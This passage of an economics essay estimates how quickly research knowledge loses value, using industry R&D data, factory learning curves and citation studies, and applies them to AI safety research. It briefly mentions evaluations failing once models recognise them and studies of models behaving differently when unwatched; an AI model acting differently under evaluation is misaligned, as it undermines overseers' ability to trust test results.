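The first dollars help most, and the gain approaches a ceiling of r. Spending an amount equal to the constant c gets the firm 63% of the way to the ceiling, and spending 2c gets it 86% of the way. Li and Hall set r at 8.9%, the average return on all assets of US non-financial corporations between 1987 and 2007, because in equilibrium research should earn about as much as a firm's other investments. They also use r as the discount rate for firms' future profits.

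The gain starts two years after the spending and then shrinks by a share a every year, where a is the annual loss. (In the earlier notation, d = −ln(1 − a).) Sales meanwhile grow at a rate g. Adding up the discounted gains over all future years, one more dollar of research brings in

(q · r/c) · exp(−R/c) · (1 + g)² / [(1 + r) · (r + a − g + g·a)].

A firm that maximises profit keeps spending until this equals one dollar. Li and Hall take R, q and g from the data and assume a value for r. They then choose the a and c that make the equation hold as closely as possible over the years 1987 to 2007. The scale c grows at the same pace as the industry's research spending.

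They did this for ten industries. The table gives the five estimates most relevant to AI and, for comparison, the 15% that most economists assume. The half-lives and ten-year figures are calculated from their annual rates.

| Industry | Annual loss | Half-life (years) | Value left after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmaceuticals | 11.2% | 5.8 | 30% |
| Conventional assumption | 15% | 4.3 | 20% |
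| Semiconductors | 22.6% | 2.7 | 8% |
| Scientific research services | 29.5% | 2.0 | 3% |
| Software | 30.8% | 1.9 | 3% |
| Computers and peripherals | 36.3% | 1.5 | 1% |

Taken at face value, these estimates imply that software research loses half its value in less than two years, and that the conventional depreciation rate is far too low for the industries closest to AI. The order of the industries is believable, because drug research takes a long time and has strong patents, while computer hardware has become more like a commodity with a short product life.

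Li and Hall assume that each firm already knows how fast its research will lose value, so their estimates reflect what firms expected. A change of technology that surprised a whole industry would affect the estimates only later, when firms adjusted their budgets.

### How far the numbers move

One of the ten estimates is 73.3%, for motor vehicles. That estimate fell to 11.9% when Li and Hall lowered the assumed return from 8.9% to 1% because American carmakers had lost money during the period. The aerospace estimate fell from 33.9% to 6.3%.

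Lowering the assumed return, r, lowers the estimated annual loss, a, because data on spending and sales determine only c and the value of r / [(1 + r) · (r + a − g + g·a)], where g is the annual growth of sales. If an economist cuts r to about a ninth, the term r + a − g + g·a has to shrink about eightfold to keep the ratio the same, and most of that reduction comes from a. The two estimates for motor vehicles are consistent with each other if sales grew by about 3.5% a year. At that growth rate, an assumed return of zero would give an annual loss of g/(1 + g), or 3.4%, which depends only on the growth of sales.

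Li and Hall acknowledge that when research earns less than firms expected, their model counts the shortfall as depreciation. A carmaker that sold its cars at a loss could therefore appear to have research that lost three quarters of its value every year, even if its engineers' work was as useful as ever.

Li and Hall's estimates also depend on the statistical technique. Using one that guards against feedback between sales and research budgets, they got depreciation rates of 33.1% for motor vehicles and 25.1%, down from 48.9%, for computer system design. The software estimate changed less, to 33.5%. Their August 2016 draft also uses the accounts of listed companies, from which they estimated a rate of 88.0% for aerospace.

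The revised paper of January 2018 also has an unexplained inconsistency. One table tests how much the results depend on the assumed lag and return, and one of its columns uses the same lag, return and method as the headline estimates, so the two should agree. In the August 2016 draft they match to the decimal point for all ten industries. In the revision the headline estimates are unchanged, but the column now has software at 40.0% instead of 30.8%, computers at 24.0% instead of 36.3% and motor vehicles at 27.7% instead of 73.3%. Li and Hall give no reason, and nothing in the paper establishes which set is right. They discuss the headline figures and compare them with other studies, which is a reason to prefer those figures, but it doesn't make differences of ten percentage points reliable.

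Earlier studies vary even more. Li and Hall's summary of the literature includes these rates for drug research alone:

- −11% from Hall's production functions (for drugs and medical instruments together)
- 15% from Hall's market values, for the same group
- 41% from a 2010 study of market values by Warusawitharana
- 88% to 100% from a 2003 study of 40 firms by Knott and colleagues

To adjust investment figures for inflation, *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) considers using the rate of obsolescence as a proxy for the rate of technological progress, but notes that published estimates of obsolescence are "very disparate".

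The conventional 15% rate is still used partly because statistical agencies had to choose a rate. For the 2007 accounts, Mead excluded both sets of Hall's industry estimates, judging one unreasonably low and the other unreasonably high. For each industry he took the midpoint of the remaining studies, then scaled the midpoints down to centre them more closely on 15%. The resulting rates were 18% for transport equipment, 16.5% for computers and electronics, 11% for chemicals and 15% for everything else. These compromises are sensible but are not independent evidence for 15%, because Mead built that figure into them.

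### Asking firms and inventors

In back-to-back surveys in 2011 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked 1,701 firms directly how long their research stays useful. About 43% responded, and their median estimate was six years.

Li and Hall report that when the same person answered twice for the same company, the two answers differed by 3.9 years on average, and when two different people answered, they differed by 4.5 years. These are large errors for a service life of six years. An American survey in 2010 had gone worse, with only 2.1% of firms responding and most of those unable to answer the questions about service life correctly. The British statisticians eventually adopted a depreciation rate of 16% for all industries.

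Even a reliable answer about how long research stays useful would have to be converted into an annual depreciation rate, and there is no agreed way to do that. Li and Hall treat a ten-year life as an annual loss of roughly 20%, while De Rassenfosse and Jaffe assume a straight-line decline and get 10%. The choice matters for the British data, where the median life is six years but rises to ten when firms are weighted by their research spending.

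*Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2018) uses inventors' own estimates of the revenue from their inventions over time, which are better evidence than service lives. The estimates come from the Australian Inventor Survey, which covered 2,259 patent applications filed between 1986 and 2005. They let de Rassenfosse and Jaffe measure the decline in revenue directly, without deducing it from fees, share prices or research budgets. The published version puts the depreciation rate at 2% to 7% a year. The working paper put it at 1% to 5%, with a faster loss, averaging 8% to 9%, in the first two years.

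At 7% annual depreciation, an invention keeps 48% of its value after ten years, and at 2% it keeps 82%. Both figures are far above any in Li and Hall's table. The early losses were largest in radio, television and communication equipment, and drugs again lost value most slowly, so the two studies rank the industries in roughly the same order but give different rates.

This is the most direct evidence available, but it has weaknesses. The revenue figures are the inventors' estimates, not audited accounts. The sample includes only inventions promising enough for somebody to file a patent application, so it leaves out research that led nowhere. The BEA, by contrast, counts failed projects as part of the research stock, on the view that firms learn from failures too. Li and Hall's figures cover whole industries and have a different problem, since anything that makes firms spend less on research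 can look like depreciation. The true rate for industrial research could easily lie between the two sets of estimates. The 15% figure also lies between them, but it doesn't come from measurement.

### Private and social depreciation

All these rates measure how fast the income that owners can earn from their research declines. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe call this private depreciation and distinguish it from social depreciation, the fall in the value of the research to everyone, including competitors, customers and later inventors.

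The private and social value of research depreciate at different rates because research can lose private value in two ways. Rivals may copy it, or they may overtake it with something better. Copying can wipe out the owner's profit without any loss to the public, which may even gain because more people use the idea and pay less for it. Overtaking usually reduces social value too, since people need the older idea less. Its effect on the owner is less predictable, because the owner may keep selling the old product or may also own the new one. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe conclude that social value should generally depreciate more slowly than private value.

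Pakes and Schankerman made much the same point in 1984. They attributed the decline in revenue to new innovations and the difficulty of keeping knowledge private, not to the knowledge becoming less productive. An idea tends to spread when it is used and when scientists change jobs.

Industrial depreciation estimates reflect how long firms can earn money from research, as well as how quickly its ideas become outdated. In a 2015 study, Li found that research at the market leaders depreciated more slowly than research at their followers in every US high-tech industry she examined. The leaders were probably better at continuing to earn money from their knowledge, which was not necessarily more durable. Likewise, the low rate for drugs reflects patents and other barriers to competitors as well as the slow pace of drug research. Patents do not keep ideas scientifically current, but De Rassenfosse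 and Jaffe found that having a patent granted lowered the depreciation rate by one or two percentage points. In the working paper, only patents that effectively prevented copying had this effect.

If copying accounts for much of private depreciation, rates should be lower for a whole industry than for a single firm, because knowledge that leaks from one firm usually stays within the industry. The August 2016 draft offers some support, as industry-wide data gave lower rates than listed companies' accounts in eight of the ten industries, including 36.3% against 53.5% for computers and 30.8% against 35.0% for software. But the two datasets cover different firms, so leakage is only one possible reason. Across the literature, De Rassenfosse and Jaffe found no clear tendency for industry estimates to be lower. Industry-wide rates also leave out what customers and other industries gain.

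Patent citations come closer to measuring social obsolescence, because they show whether later inventors still build on an idea. Estimates from factory learning curves measure how quickly organizations lose production know-how.

### Which rate fits safety research

Most AI safety research that outsiders can judge appears in papers, often with the code. Its value lies in making AI systems safer, whoever uses it. If a rival company copies a published method for detecting prompt injections, the method does more good. The right depreciation rate for such research is therefore the social rate, which should exclude losses from copying.

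Some companies keep safety techniques to themselves, and a more reliable model may help them win customers. Private depreciation is relevant to those companies' accountants, but still not to a funder who cares about the risk from AI.

Safety research could depreciate faster than the 30.8% estimated for software research, because a safety method can stop working, as an evaluation does once models recognise it. Industrial revenue data include some losses of this kind, such as when software no longer runs on new computers, but economists have not separated them from losses to ordinary competition. Safety research may lose less value than industrial research through copying and more through failure, and the data do not show which effect is larger.

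No industry is a close match in other respects either. Software is the closest in subject, and Li and Hall also estimated rates for overlapping five-year periods between 1987 and 2007. The depreciation rate for software fell between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, which they attribute to the spread of personal computers with Microsoft's Windows and Intel's processors. Software research lasted longer once it had a stable platform. A machine learning paradigm is roughly this kind of platform, so we would expect safety research to age slowly within a paradigm and quickly when the paradigm changes. But the software rate measures only the loss of private value to firms, and the data end in 2007, well before the first of the safety work at issue here.

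Pharmaceutical companies, like safety researchers, put a lot of effort into finding out whether something is harmful before people use it. But patents and barriers to entry do much to keep their depreciation rate low, and published safety research has neither. Biotechnology firms did more than 65% of the research in the "scientific research services" industry in 2009, so that industry is less similar to safety research than its name suggests.

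Government and nonprofit research is probably the best match for AI safety research in its aims and openness, but its official depreciation rate is an assumption. Mead assigned it 15% because the studies he reviewed covered only businesses, though he noted that it probably contains more basic research and so depreciates more slowly. Problem statements and theory in AI safety may also depreciate more slowly, but a filter tuned to one model does not.

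Li and Hall's numbers are also hard to apply to paradigm shifts. Their model assumes incremental innovation, which suits large established firms, and they leave drastic innovation to future versions. Their software estimate, an annual loss of 30.8%, means a d of 0.37. Shifts that wiped out the whole stock every five years would give only 0.20, so a large part of the software figure must come from what happens between shifts. That includes copying, which does not reduce the value of published safety research.

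The industrial evidence is thus compatible with both of Cook and Corlouer's guesses. Their 0.03 is an annual loss of about 3%, within the Australian range, and their 0.5 is a loss of 39%, a little above Li and Hall's figure for computers. The choice of rate affects estimates of neglectedness less than this spread suggests, because most of the work in a fast-growing field is recent. If safety research has grown by 25% a year for a long time, the stock is 92% of cumulative effort at an annual loss of 2%, 75% at 7% and 38% at 30.8%. In a replenishing field, the next researcher-year is then worth between 1.1 and 2.7 times what cumulative effort implies. These estimates differ by a factor of only about 2.4, although the highest depreciation rate, measured continuously, is 18 times the lowest.

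## Learning curves and forgetting in production

The industry rates, such as 30.8% a year for software, are estimated from what research earns. Factories allow a more direct test, because managers record how many hours of labour each ship or aircraft takes. If a plant's experience lasts, its costs should depend on everything it has ever built, but if experience fades, they should depend mainly on recent production. Economists have tested these predictions against each other since 1990.

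### Adding decay to the learning curve

As an organisation makes more of something, each unit gets cheaper, though by less and less. In the usual model, which Lapré (2011) describes in *Inside the Learning Curve*, the logarithm of unit cost falls in a straight line as the logarithm of cumulative output rises. That means

unit cost = (cost of the first unit) · Q^(−w),

where Q is the number of units made so far and w is the steepness of the curve. Every doubling of Q cuts the cost by the same percentage. For solar panels the cut is about 20%, according to Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, which makes w about 0.32. The percentage varies enormously between organisations. Lapré cites a collection of more than 100 studies in which a doubling of output left unit cost at anything from 55% to 108% of its earlier level, so a few producers got worse with practice.

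Like the law of logarithmic returns, the learning curve counts the oldest unit of experience as much as the newest. To drop that assumption, economists replace Q with a stock of experience, K:

K this month = ρ · (K last month) + output this month.

The monthly retention rate, ρ, is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If ρ is 1, K is cumulative output, so the ordinary learning curve is a special case. Economists estimate ρ along with w, and the decay term improves the fit if the estimate of ρ is clearly below 1. This is a monthly version of the research stock equation. It also has the replenishing form, because a plant that has lost experience can regain it as easily as it gained it the first time.

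The test works only if output rises and falls, because both models fit steady growth equally well, as they do with smooth research budgets. Their predictions differ after a halt in production. Suppose a shipyard whose costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output closes for six months. The ordinary curve predicts the same cost when it reopens, because cumulative output has not changed. The model with forgetting predicts that the first ships after the halt will cost 10% more than the last ones before it if monthly retention is 0.95, and 74% more if it is 0.75.

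### The Liberty ships

The best-known data come from the Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that the United States built during the Second World War. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, as Thompson (1999) reports in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, and labour productivity rose by about 40% a year. Because the yards kept building one design, knowledge of how to build it had little chance to become obsolete, so any loss of knowledge in these data should be due to forgetting.

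Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied learning and forgetting in shipyards in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*. Their estimates imply that the yards lost about a quarter of their stock of experience every month, which would leave 3% after a year. They concluded that cumulative output significantly overstates how long learning persists. Hiring and departures had no significant effect on productivity, so the yards seem to have forgotten for some reason other than the loss of experienced workers.

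Seventeen years later, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used new data from original records in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". *Sources and Consequences of Knowledge Depreciation* (Grubler and Nemet, 2012), a review written for an assessment of energy technology, put Thompson's estimates at 4% to 6% a month, which would leave 48% to 61% of the knowledge after a year. It also cites a 2009 study of the same ships by Kim and Seo that again found a rate of about 26% a month.

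Thompson's estimates deserve more weight, because the archive data let him control for changes in what each yard was building. If a yard moves its workers to a more difficult ship, hours per ship go up and the yard appears to have forgotten something. Yards that switched from Liberty ships to the newer Victory ships lost some of the savings they had made by repeating one design. Their workers still knew how to build Liberty ships, so this loss was obsolescence, but an economist who ignored the change of product would have called it forgetting.

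### Aircraft

The other classic case is the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner made by Lockheed. Its costs fell at first and later rose. The ordinary learning curve cannot explain the rise, because it ties cost to cumulative output, which never goes down. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard showed that the decay of experience over time could explain the pattern. He found that experience typically depreciated by about 40% a year, or 4% a month, which is far slower than the first Liberty ship estimate and close to the lower end of the range that Grubler and Nemet attribute to Thompson. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only in part to the next, a separate loss caused by the change in product.

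Grubler and Nemet attribute the forgetting to a long halt in production, during which Lockheed dismissed the plant's entire staff, including managers. In their account, costs were much higher when production resumed and did not come down again. The persistently high costs fit the decay model poorly, because a plant that has lost its experience is back on the steep part of the learning curve, where costs should fall quickly unless it builds very few aircraft.

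Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski thought there was a simpler explanation than forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner in the 1980s as economists at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. As Clement (2011) recounts in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they and Kleiner first looked at the costs of the MD-80 and the TriStar around labour strikes. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then soon returned to normal. Next they built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages, and airlines' demands for spare parts, which the factory sometimes had to take from unfinished planes. The model closely matched the MD-80's actual costs, including the high costs when output was growing to meet new orders. They had no data on shortages for the TriStar and used a proxy, but forgetting again became much less important.

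In their published paper, *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) concluded that the simpler explanations fit the data at least as well as forgetting does. The decay term clearly improves on cumulative output alone, but much of the improvement may come from variables that the earlier models left out. The strike evidence is less persuasive because supervisors keep working on the line during a strike, whereas Lockheed's halt removed them too. A plant could easily go through a strike without losing what it had learned, yet lose it in a halt like Lockheed's.

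Lapré found only two studies, of bomber aircraft and of tyre cord, that compared cumulative output, time since production began, and the plant's highest output rate to date as measures of experience. In both, the highest rate explained costs best. The highest rate to date never falls, so it cannot capture forgetting, and it does not count repetition as experience. Plants apparently learned most when they had to solve new problems.

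### Energy technology

Grubler and Nemet distinguish obsolescence from forgetting, which they attribute to staff turnover and erratic funding. Wind power provides the clearest comparison because there are estimates of both losses for it.

The first estimate comes from citations to a set of highly cited American wind patents. Citations peaked after about five years and then declined by roughly 10% a year. A patent publicly describes the invention in full, so the knowledge survives even if everyone who worked on it leaves. The 10% decline therefore measures only obsolescence, and probably understates it, since the most cited patents should age more slowly than ordinary ones.

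The second estimate is for wind farm operators during the Californian boom of the 1980s and 1990s. They improved with experience, but they lost half of any new knowledge in less than three months, so no more than about 6% was left after a year. Few operators had a reason to write down what they learned. Companies often went bankrupt, many employees left, and the turbines produced very little from September to March. The design knowledge in the patents remained useful during the same period.

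Grubler and Nemet report that knowledge about solar cells depreciates by about 30% a year. The estimate comes from a model of the Japanese industry that counts each firm's own research and what it learned from other firms. They attribute the difference from wind mainly to the faster pace of solar technology. The figure therefore mostly reflects obsolescence, although a model of firms' research stocks cannot rule out some forgetting.

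Services are at the other extreme, with losses of 25% to 50% a month, or nearly everything in a year. Darr, Argote and Epple's study of 36 pizza stores is the standard example. Making a pizza changes very little from year to year, but staff turnover in such businesses can reach 300% a year. Engineering design firms lose less than 5% a year. They keep their old designs for reuse, and only about 3% of their staff leave annually.

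| Setting | Estimated loss | Left after one year | Kind of loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | about 25% a month | 3% | Forgetting |
| Liberty ships, 2007 estimate | 0 to 6% a month | 48% to 100% | Forgetting |
| TriStar aircraft | about 40% a year | 60% | Forgetting, though disputed |
| Pizza stores and similar services | 25% to 50% a month | 0 to 3% | Forgetting |
| Running Californian wind farms | half in under 3 months | 6% at most | Forgetting |
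| Wind turbine patents | about 10% a year | 90% | Obsolescence |
| Japanese solar cells | about 30% a year | 70% | Mostly obsolescence |

Grubler and Nemet also applied an assumed annual depreciation rate of 20% to government research budgets from 1974 to 2007. Members of the International Energy Agency spent $236 billion on nuclear research, most heavily around 1982, and $38 billion on energy efficiency, at a steadier pace. By 2007 the remaining stocks were worth about $22 billion and $7 billion. Nuclear research had received 6.2 times as much money as efficiency research, but its remaining stock was only 3.1 times as large. Its annual spending in 2007 was 2.9 times as large. If 20% is about right, a funder comparing how crowded the two fields were would have made a much smaller error by using current budgets than by adding up all past spending.

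Grubler and Nemet calculate from the same figures that a total of $100 billion in nuclear research spending, growing by 4% a year, would have produced the same stock of knowledge in 2007. They describe the other $136 billion as a saving. This overstates the benefit of steady funding, because the early spending also produced a much larger stock in the 1980s, when governments were building reactors and could use it.

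### Paradigm shifts and staff turnover

A machine learning paradigm shift mostly resembles obsolescence rather than forgetting. Anyone can still read "AI Safety Gridworlds" and run its code, and several of the people who worked on learning agents in 2017 have since worked on language models. They kept their knowledge of the older systems, but it became less useful because developers were building something else, much as knowledge of Liberty ships became less useful to a yard that had switched to Victory ships.

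The rates of forgetting from shipyards and pizza stores are thus poor estimates of how much knowledge a paradigm shift destroys. Grubler and Nemet think knowledge gained on the job is especially fragile because, unlike research, it seldom goes through review and publication. A safety researcher who publishes a method along with its code has already done what the wind farm operators failed to do. Documentation can preserve knowledge even when work stops. In the 1980s, American national laboratories carefully studied a group of solar thermal power plants in California, and their reports kept much of the design knowledge available during the 15 years when nobody built another commercial plant.

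But documentation does not stop obsolescence, and a shift can lead to forgetting later, because people stop practising the skills for a kind of system once it falls out of use. Some practical skill in reinforcement learning, for example, may have faded before reasoning agents made it valuable again. The same may have happened in nuclear construction. The French company Areva received no reactor orders between 1992 and the Olkiluoto-3 project in Finland, which fell at least three years behind schedule and went 50% over budget. Areva blamed its foreign partners, but an identical reactor built in France by French institutions was a year late after one year of construction. Grubler and Nemet suggest that even routine skills with concrete may have decayed.

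Staff turnover would add to the losses from obsolescence every year, whether or not the paradigm changed. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet found that turnover caused twice as much forgetting in ambulance companies as the decay of skills among people who stayed. Turnover had no measurable effect in the Liberty shipyards, but welding a standard ship is easier to hand over than running experiments on a new model. A safety team is more like a software team than a shipyard, and Lapré cites research in which software teams learned faster when their members had worked together before.

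Suppose that obsolescence alone gives a d of 0.15, a fifth of a safety team leaves each year, and half of what the team knows is not written down. Turnover then adds about 0.10, for a total of 0.25. After five years, 29% of a piece of work would still be useful, compared with 47% without turnover. In a field growing by 25% a year, the stock would be 47% of cumulative effort, compared with 60% without turnover. The turnover rate and the unwritten share are guesses, and a team that documents its failed experiments as well as its successes could make the unwritten share much smaller.

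The extra loss also depends on where people go. An ambulance company that loses a paramedic to a rival is worse off, but the region still has the paramedic. If a safety researcher moves from one AI company to another, the first company loses know-how, but the field keeps most of it, except skills specific to that company's internal tools and models. A funder should count only the departures that take someone out of safety research.

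## Citation records and the turnover of research agendas

Unlike factory experience, published research leaves a record of its use, because later papers cite the earlier ones they draw on. If researchers cite a paper less every year, it is probably becoming less useful to them. Nobody seems to have used citations to measure how fast AI safety research ages. But there are good data on patents and machine learning, and annual reviews of AI safety list which lines of research are still active.

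### How to measure the age of a literature

A backward-looking study records the ages of the references in one year's papers, while a forward-looking study counts the citations one year's papers receive in each later year. Egghe and Rousseau (2000), in *Aging, obsolescence, impact, growth and utilization*, point out that backward-looking studies are easier because they need only reference lists, whereas a forward-looking study of new work takes years. Either kind yields a half-life, the time in which citations fall by half.

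In a growing field, backward-looking half-lives come out too short because there are fewer older papers to cite. Suppose references decline by 35% for each year of age, so that for every 100 references to papers from 2025 there are 65 to papers from 2024. If output grows by 20% a year, citations per available paper fall to 0.65 × 1.2, or 0.78, of their previous level with each year of age. The papers therefore age by 22% a year, and growth in output accounts for the rest of the 35% decline. With continuous rates, subtracting the growth rate from the rate of decline gives the aging rate, so a decline of 0.35 and growth of 0.20 mean the papers age at 0.15.

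*On the influence of growth on obsolescence* (Egghe, 1993) proved that growth has the opposite effect on forward-looking studies, because each year there are more new papers to cite the old ones. Reference lists have also become longer, which makes old papers look more durable than they are. In natural language processing (NLP), the average list grew by 42% between 2014 and 2021, or about 5% a year.

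### Patents

Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High are the Giants' Shoulders*, took a random 1% of the patents granted in the United States from 1975 to 1992 (12,592 patents) and traced their 81,777 citations to earlier patents. To correct for growth in the number of patents, they divided the citations to each past year's patents by the number of patents from that year.

In their model, the chance that a new patent cites a particular older one is proportional to

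p · exp(−u·M) · (1 − exp(−v·T)),

where T is the number of years between the two patents and M is the number of new ideas that inventors produced in the meantime. The last factor rises with time because news of an invention takes a while to spread, between one and two years on average by their estimate. The middle factor falls as newer ideas make the old one obsolete. The potency p measures how much ideas from the older patent's year help later inventors, apart from any obsolescence.

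In this model, obsolescence depends on the number of new ideas (M) rather than elapsed time (T). An old idea becomes less useful as people come up with better ones, however long that takes. When Caballero and Jaffe replaced T with M, the model's squared errors fell by about 30%. Inventors produced far more ideas per year in 1990 than in 1900, so obsolescence sped up from about 3% a year at the start of the century to 10–12% in 1990. The average over the century was about 7%.

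If safety research ages in the same way, its depreciation rate d rises with the field's own output. Doubling the number of researchers would then double both the rate at which new work joins the stock and the rate at which old work leaves it, so the stock would approach the same plateau sooner. Caballero and Jaffe derive an equivalent result for the case where news spreads instantly. This would be discouraging for a replenishing field, where a permanent rise in annual effort was the only way to raise the plateau. But Caballero and Jaffe's stock measures how much old ideas help inventors to have new ones, whereas users of a technology lose nothing when a better idea replaces an older one.

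Caballero and Jaffe also estimated how fast a firm's market value falls, relative to its industry, if it stops inventing. For 567 large American firms from 1965 to 1981, the average was about 4% a year. Drugs had the highest rate, about 25%, although Li and Hall's model and the Australian inventors' estimates both put drug research among the slowest to lose value. Caballero and Jaffe attribute some of the variation between industries to how well patents protect inventions in each, which makes patents an inconsistent measure of ideas across industries.

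### Machine learning and language processing

Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, studied the references of about 71,500 NLP papers. Citations peak when a paper is about a year old, then decline by about 16% a year, a half-life of about four years. This half-life is not corrected for growth in the literature. If the literature had grown by 19% a year, the half-life would be the same even if researchers cited old papers as readily as new ones.

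The age of references in NLP papers rose for most of 1990 to 2014, then fell. About 30% of references in 2014 were to papers at least ten years old, compared with about 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the reversal to deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) and then to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But their measure of how widely references spread over time also fell between 1998 and 2004, so this kind of drop can happen without deep learning.

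In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) compared the age of references across 15 fields, using about 300,000 papers posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2022. The table gives the mean age in years.

| Field | 2013 | 2017 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
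| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 13.4 | 14.2 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 15.7 | 17.2 |

References became younger in every AI field and slightly older in the more mathematical fields. Nguyen and Eger think the AI trend reflects knowledge going out of date quickly more than researchers neglecting old work. But the number of papers also grew about 32-fold in language processing and 20-fold in machine learning. The mean age of references stays constant when output grows at a steady rate, but falls when growth accelerates. For example, if papers lose 8% of their usefulness a year and annual growth in output rises from 5% to 20%, the mean age eventually falls from about 7.1 years to 3.3, even though papers lose usefulness at the same rate as before.

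Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, dispute that growth explains why references are getting younger. They found the trend in many of 20 fields, most sharply in NLP, and it remained after they adjusted for the number of papers. Their adjustment is doubtful because it divides the mean age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, which lowers a growing field's score even if its references stay the same age. Growth already makes references look younger, so a correction should raise a growing field's score.

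None of these studies shows a clear break in citation age at 2012, when deep learning took off, or at 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The closest are the reversal in 2014 and a similar peak in 2015 in Wahle and colleagues' data. Nguyen and Eger's series runs from 2013 to 2022, so it can't show either break. It does cover the transformer's arrival in 2017, and the age of references in language papers fell more slowly after that year than before.

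Paper counts by topic show abrupt changes. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), fewer than 340 papers a year at five major conferences had a language-model keyword until 2022. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) lists offline reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from recorded behaviour, among the five topics whose number of papers fell most between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024.

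*Citations Are Late* (2026) examines how transformers displaced recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. Recurrent networks featured in 43% of papers on sequence modelling in 2016 and 7% in 2022, a decline of about 26% a year, while transformers rose from nothing to 47%. Three citation measures designed to detect disruption stayed near zero throughout. Citation measures can therefore fail to detect even an obvious change of method, and a smooth citation record for safety research would not rule out that much of it had become obsolete.

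### Citing and using

Most citations do not show that researchers used the cited work. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) examined 108,514 papers citing 62 language models and counted 22,504, about a fifth, that used the model as part of their method. Her automatic classifier labeled the rest as background mentions, but it missed a good many real uses, so the true share is higher, though probably still well short of all. Patent citations have a similar weakness, because the examiner decides the final list and the inventor may never have heard of the older patent.

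Counting only real use, Trišović found that a model's adoption rises, peaks and then falls. Models from 2019 peaked about four years after release, and models from 2022 after two. The time a model spends above half its peak use shrinks by about 23% with each later release year. She had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which biases the recent sample toward short-lived ones, but the trend weakened only modestly when she excluded the newest models. Findings about how one particular model behaves probably lose relevance about as fast as the model does, while a method that works on any model may stay relevant longer.

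Useful work can also go uncited. Trišović notes that researchers may stop citing a model once it is a standard part of their tools, and ideas become common knowledge in the same way. A paper that tests whether a model behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching is working on the gridworlds' absent-supervisor problem, even if it doesn't cite them. Conversely, a paper might cite the gridworlds in an opening sentence only to show that people were worrying about off switches in 2017.

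Older papers can also regain citations. Wahle and colleagues ranked NLP papers from the 1980s by their citations in the 1990s, then by their citations in the 2000s, and found practically no correlation between the two rankings. Their example is the LSTM, a recurrent network described in 1997 that became prominent only once computers were fast enough. Similarly, someone who tracked citations to reinforcement learning papers over time and stopped in 2021 might have written off work that developers of reasoning agents needed a few years later.

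### What exists for AI safety

Bibliometric studies of AI safety have measured the field's growth and topics. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that activity rose markedly from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and reports that much of the literature it reviews concerns safe reinforcement learning. Neither gives a half-life for the research, and no published estimate seems to exist.

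An estimate of obsolescence from reference lists would be nearly worthless at the moment because the field is growing so fast. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers at major machine learning and AI ethics venues in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number roughly doubled every year. At that pace, the number of references could halve with each year of a cited paper's age even if no paper became less useful. Over three quarters of the safety papers since 2020 date from 2024 and 2025, unless 2021 or 2022 had more than 2023. Cook and Corlouer guessed that spending had grown by only 25% a year, so some of the growth in papers is probably relabelling.

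The closest measurement concerns reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer and then use to train language models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that reward-model papers from 2025 cite work that is 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics, an older field with similar problems. About 62% of the references in reward-model papers are less than two years old. But if a literature doubled every year and its papers were equally likely to cite any earlier paper in it, about 75% of their references would be less than two years old. Recent references are therefore weak evidence that old work has lost its value. This comparison does not show that reward-model papers age slowly, because they also cite slower-growing fields.

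A better study would track citations to safety papers published in, say, 2017, distinguish as Trišović did between citations that use a work and those that only mention it, and adjust for the number of later papers.

### Safety agendas from one year to the next

Since 2023, a group of researchers has published an annual list of research agendas in technical AI safety. An agenda here is a line of work with shared aims or methods, which may span many papers and organisations. In the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the group complained that the field had no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned or renamed, or why.

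*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* lists 46 agendas with public output under its five thematic headings, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 74. The increase is partly due to finer sorting. For example, the single 2024 entry for capability and safety evaluations corresponds to about ten in 2025. The counts below come from a new comparison of the two lists by name and description, and another reader would classify several entries differently.

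| Fate of the 2024 agenda in the 2025 edition | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same or nearly the same name | 18 | Weak-to-strong generalization, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones |
| Renamed or merged | 15 | "Social-instinct AGI", now "Brainlike-AGI Safety" |
| No clear counterpart | 13 | "Boundaries / membranes", on the separation between agents and their surroundings |

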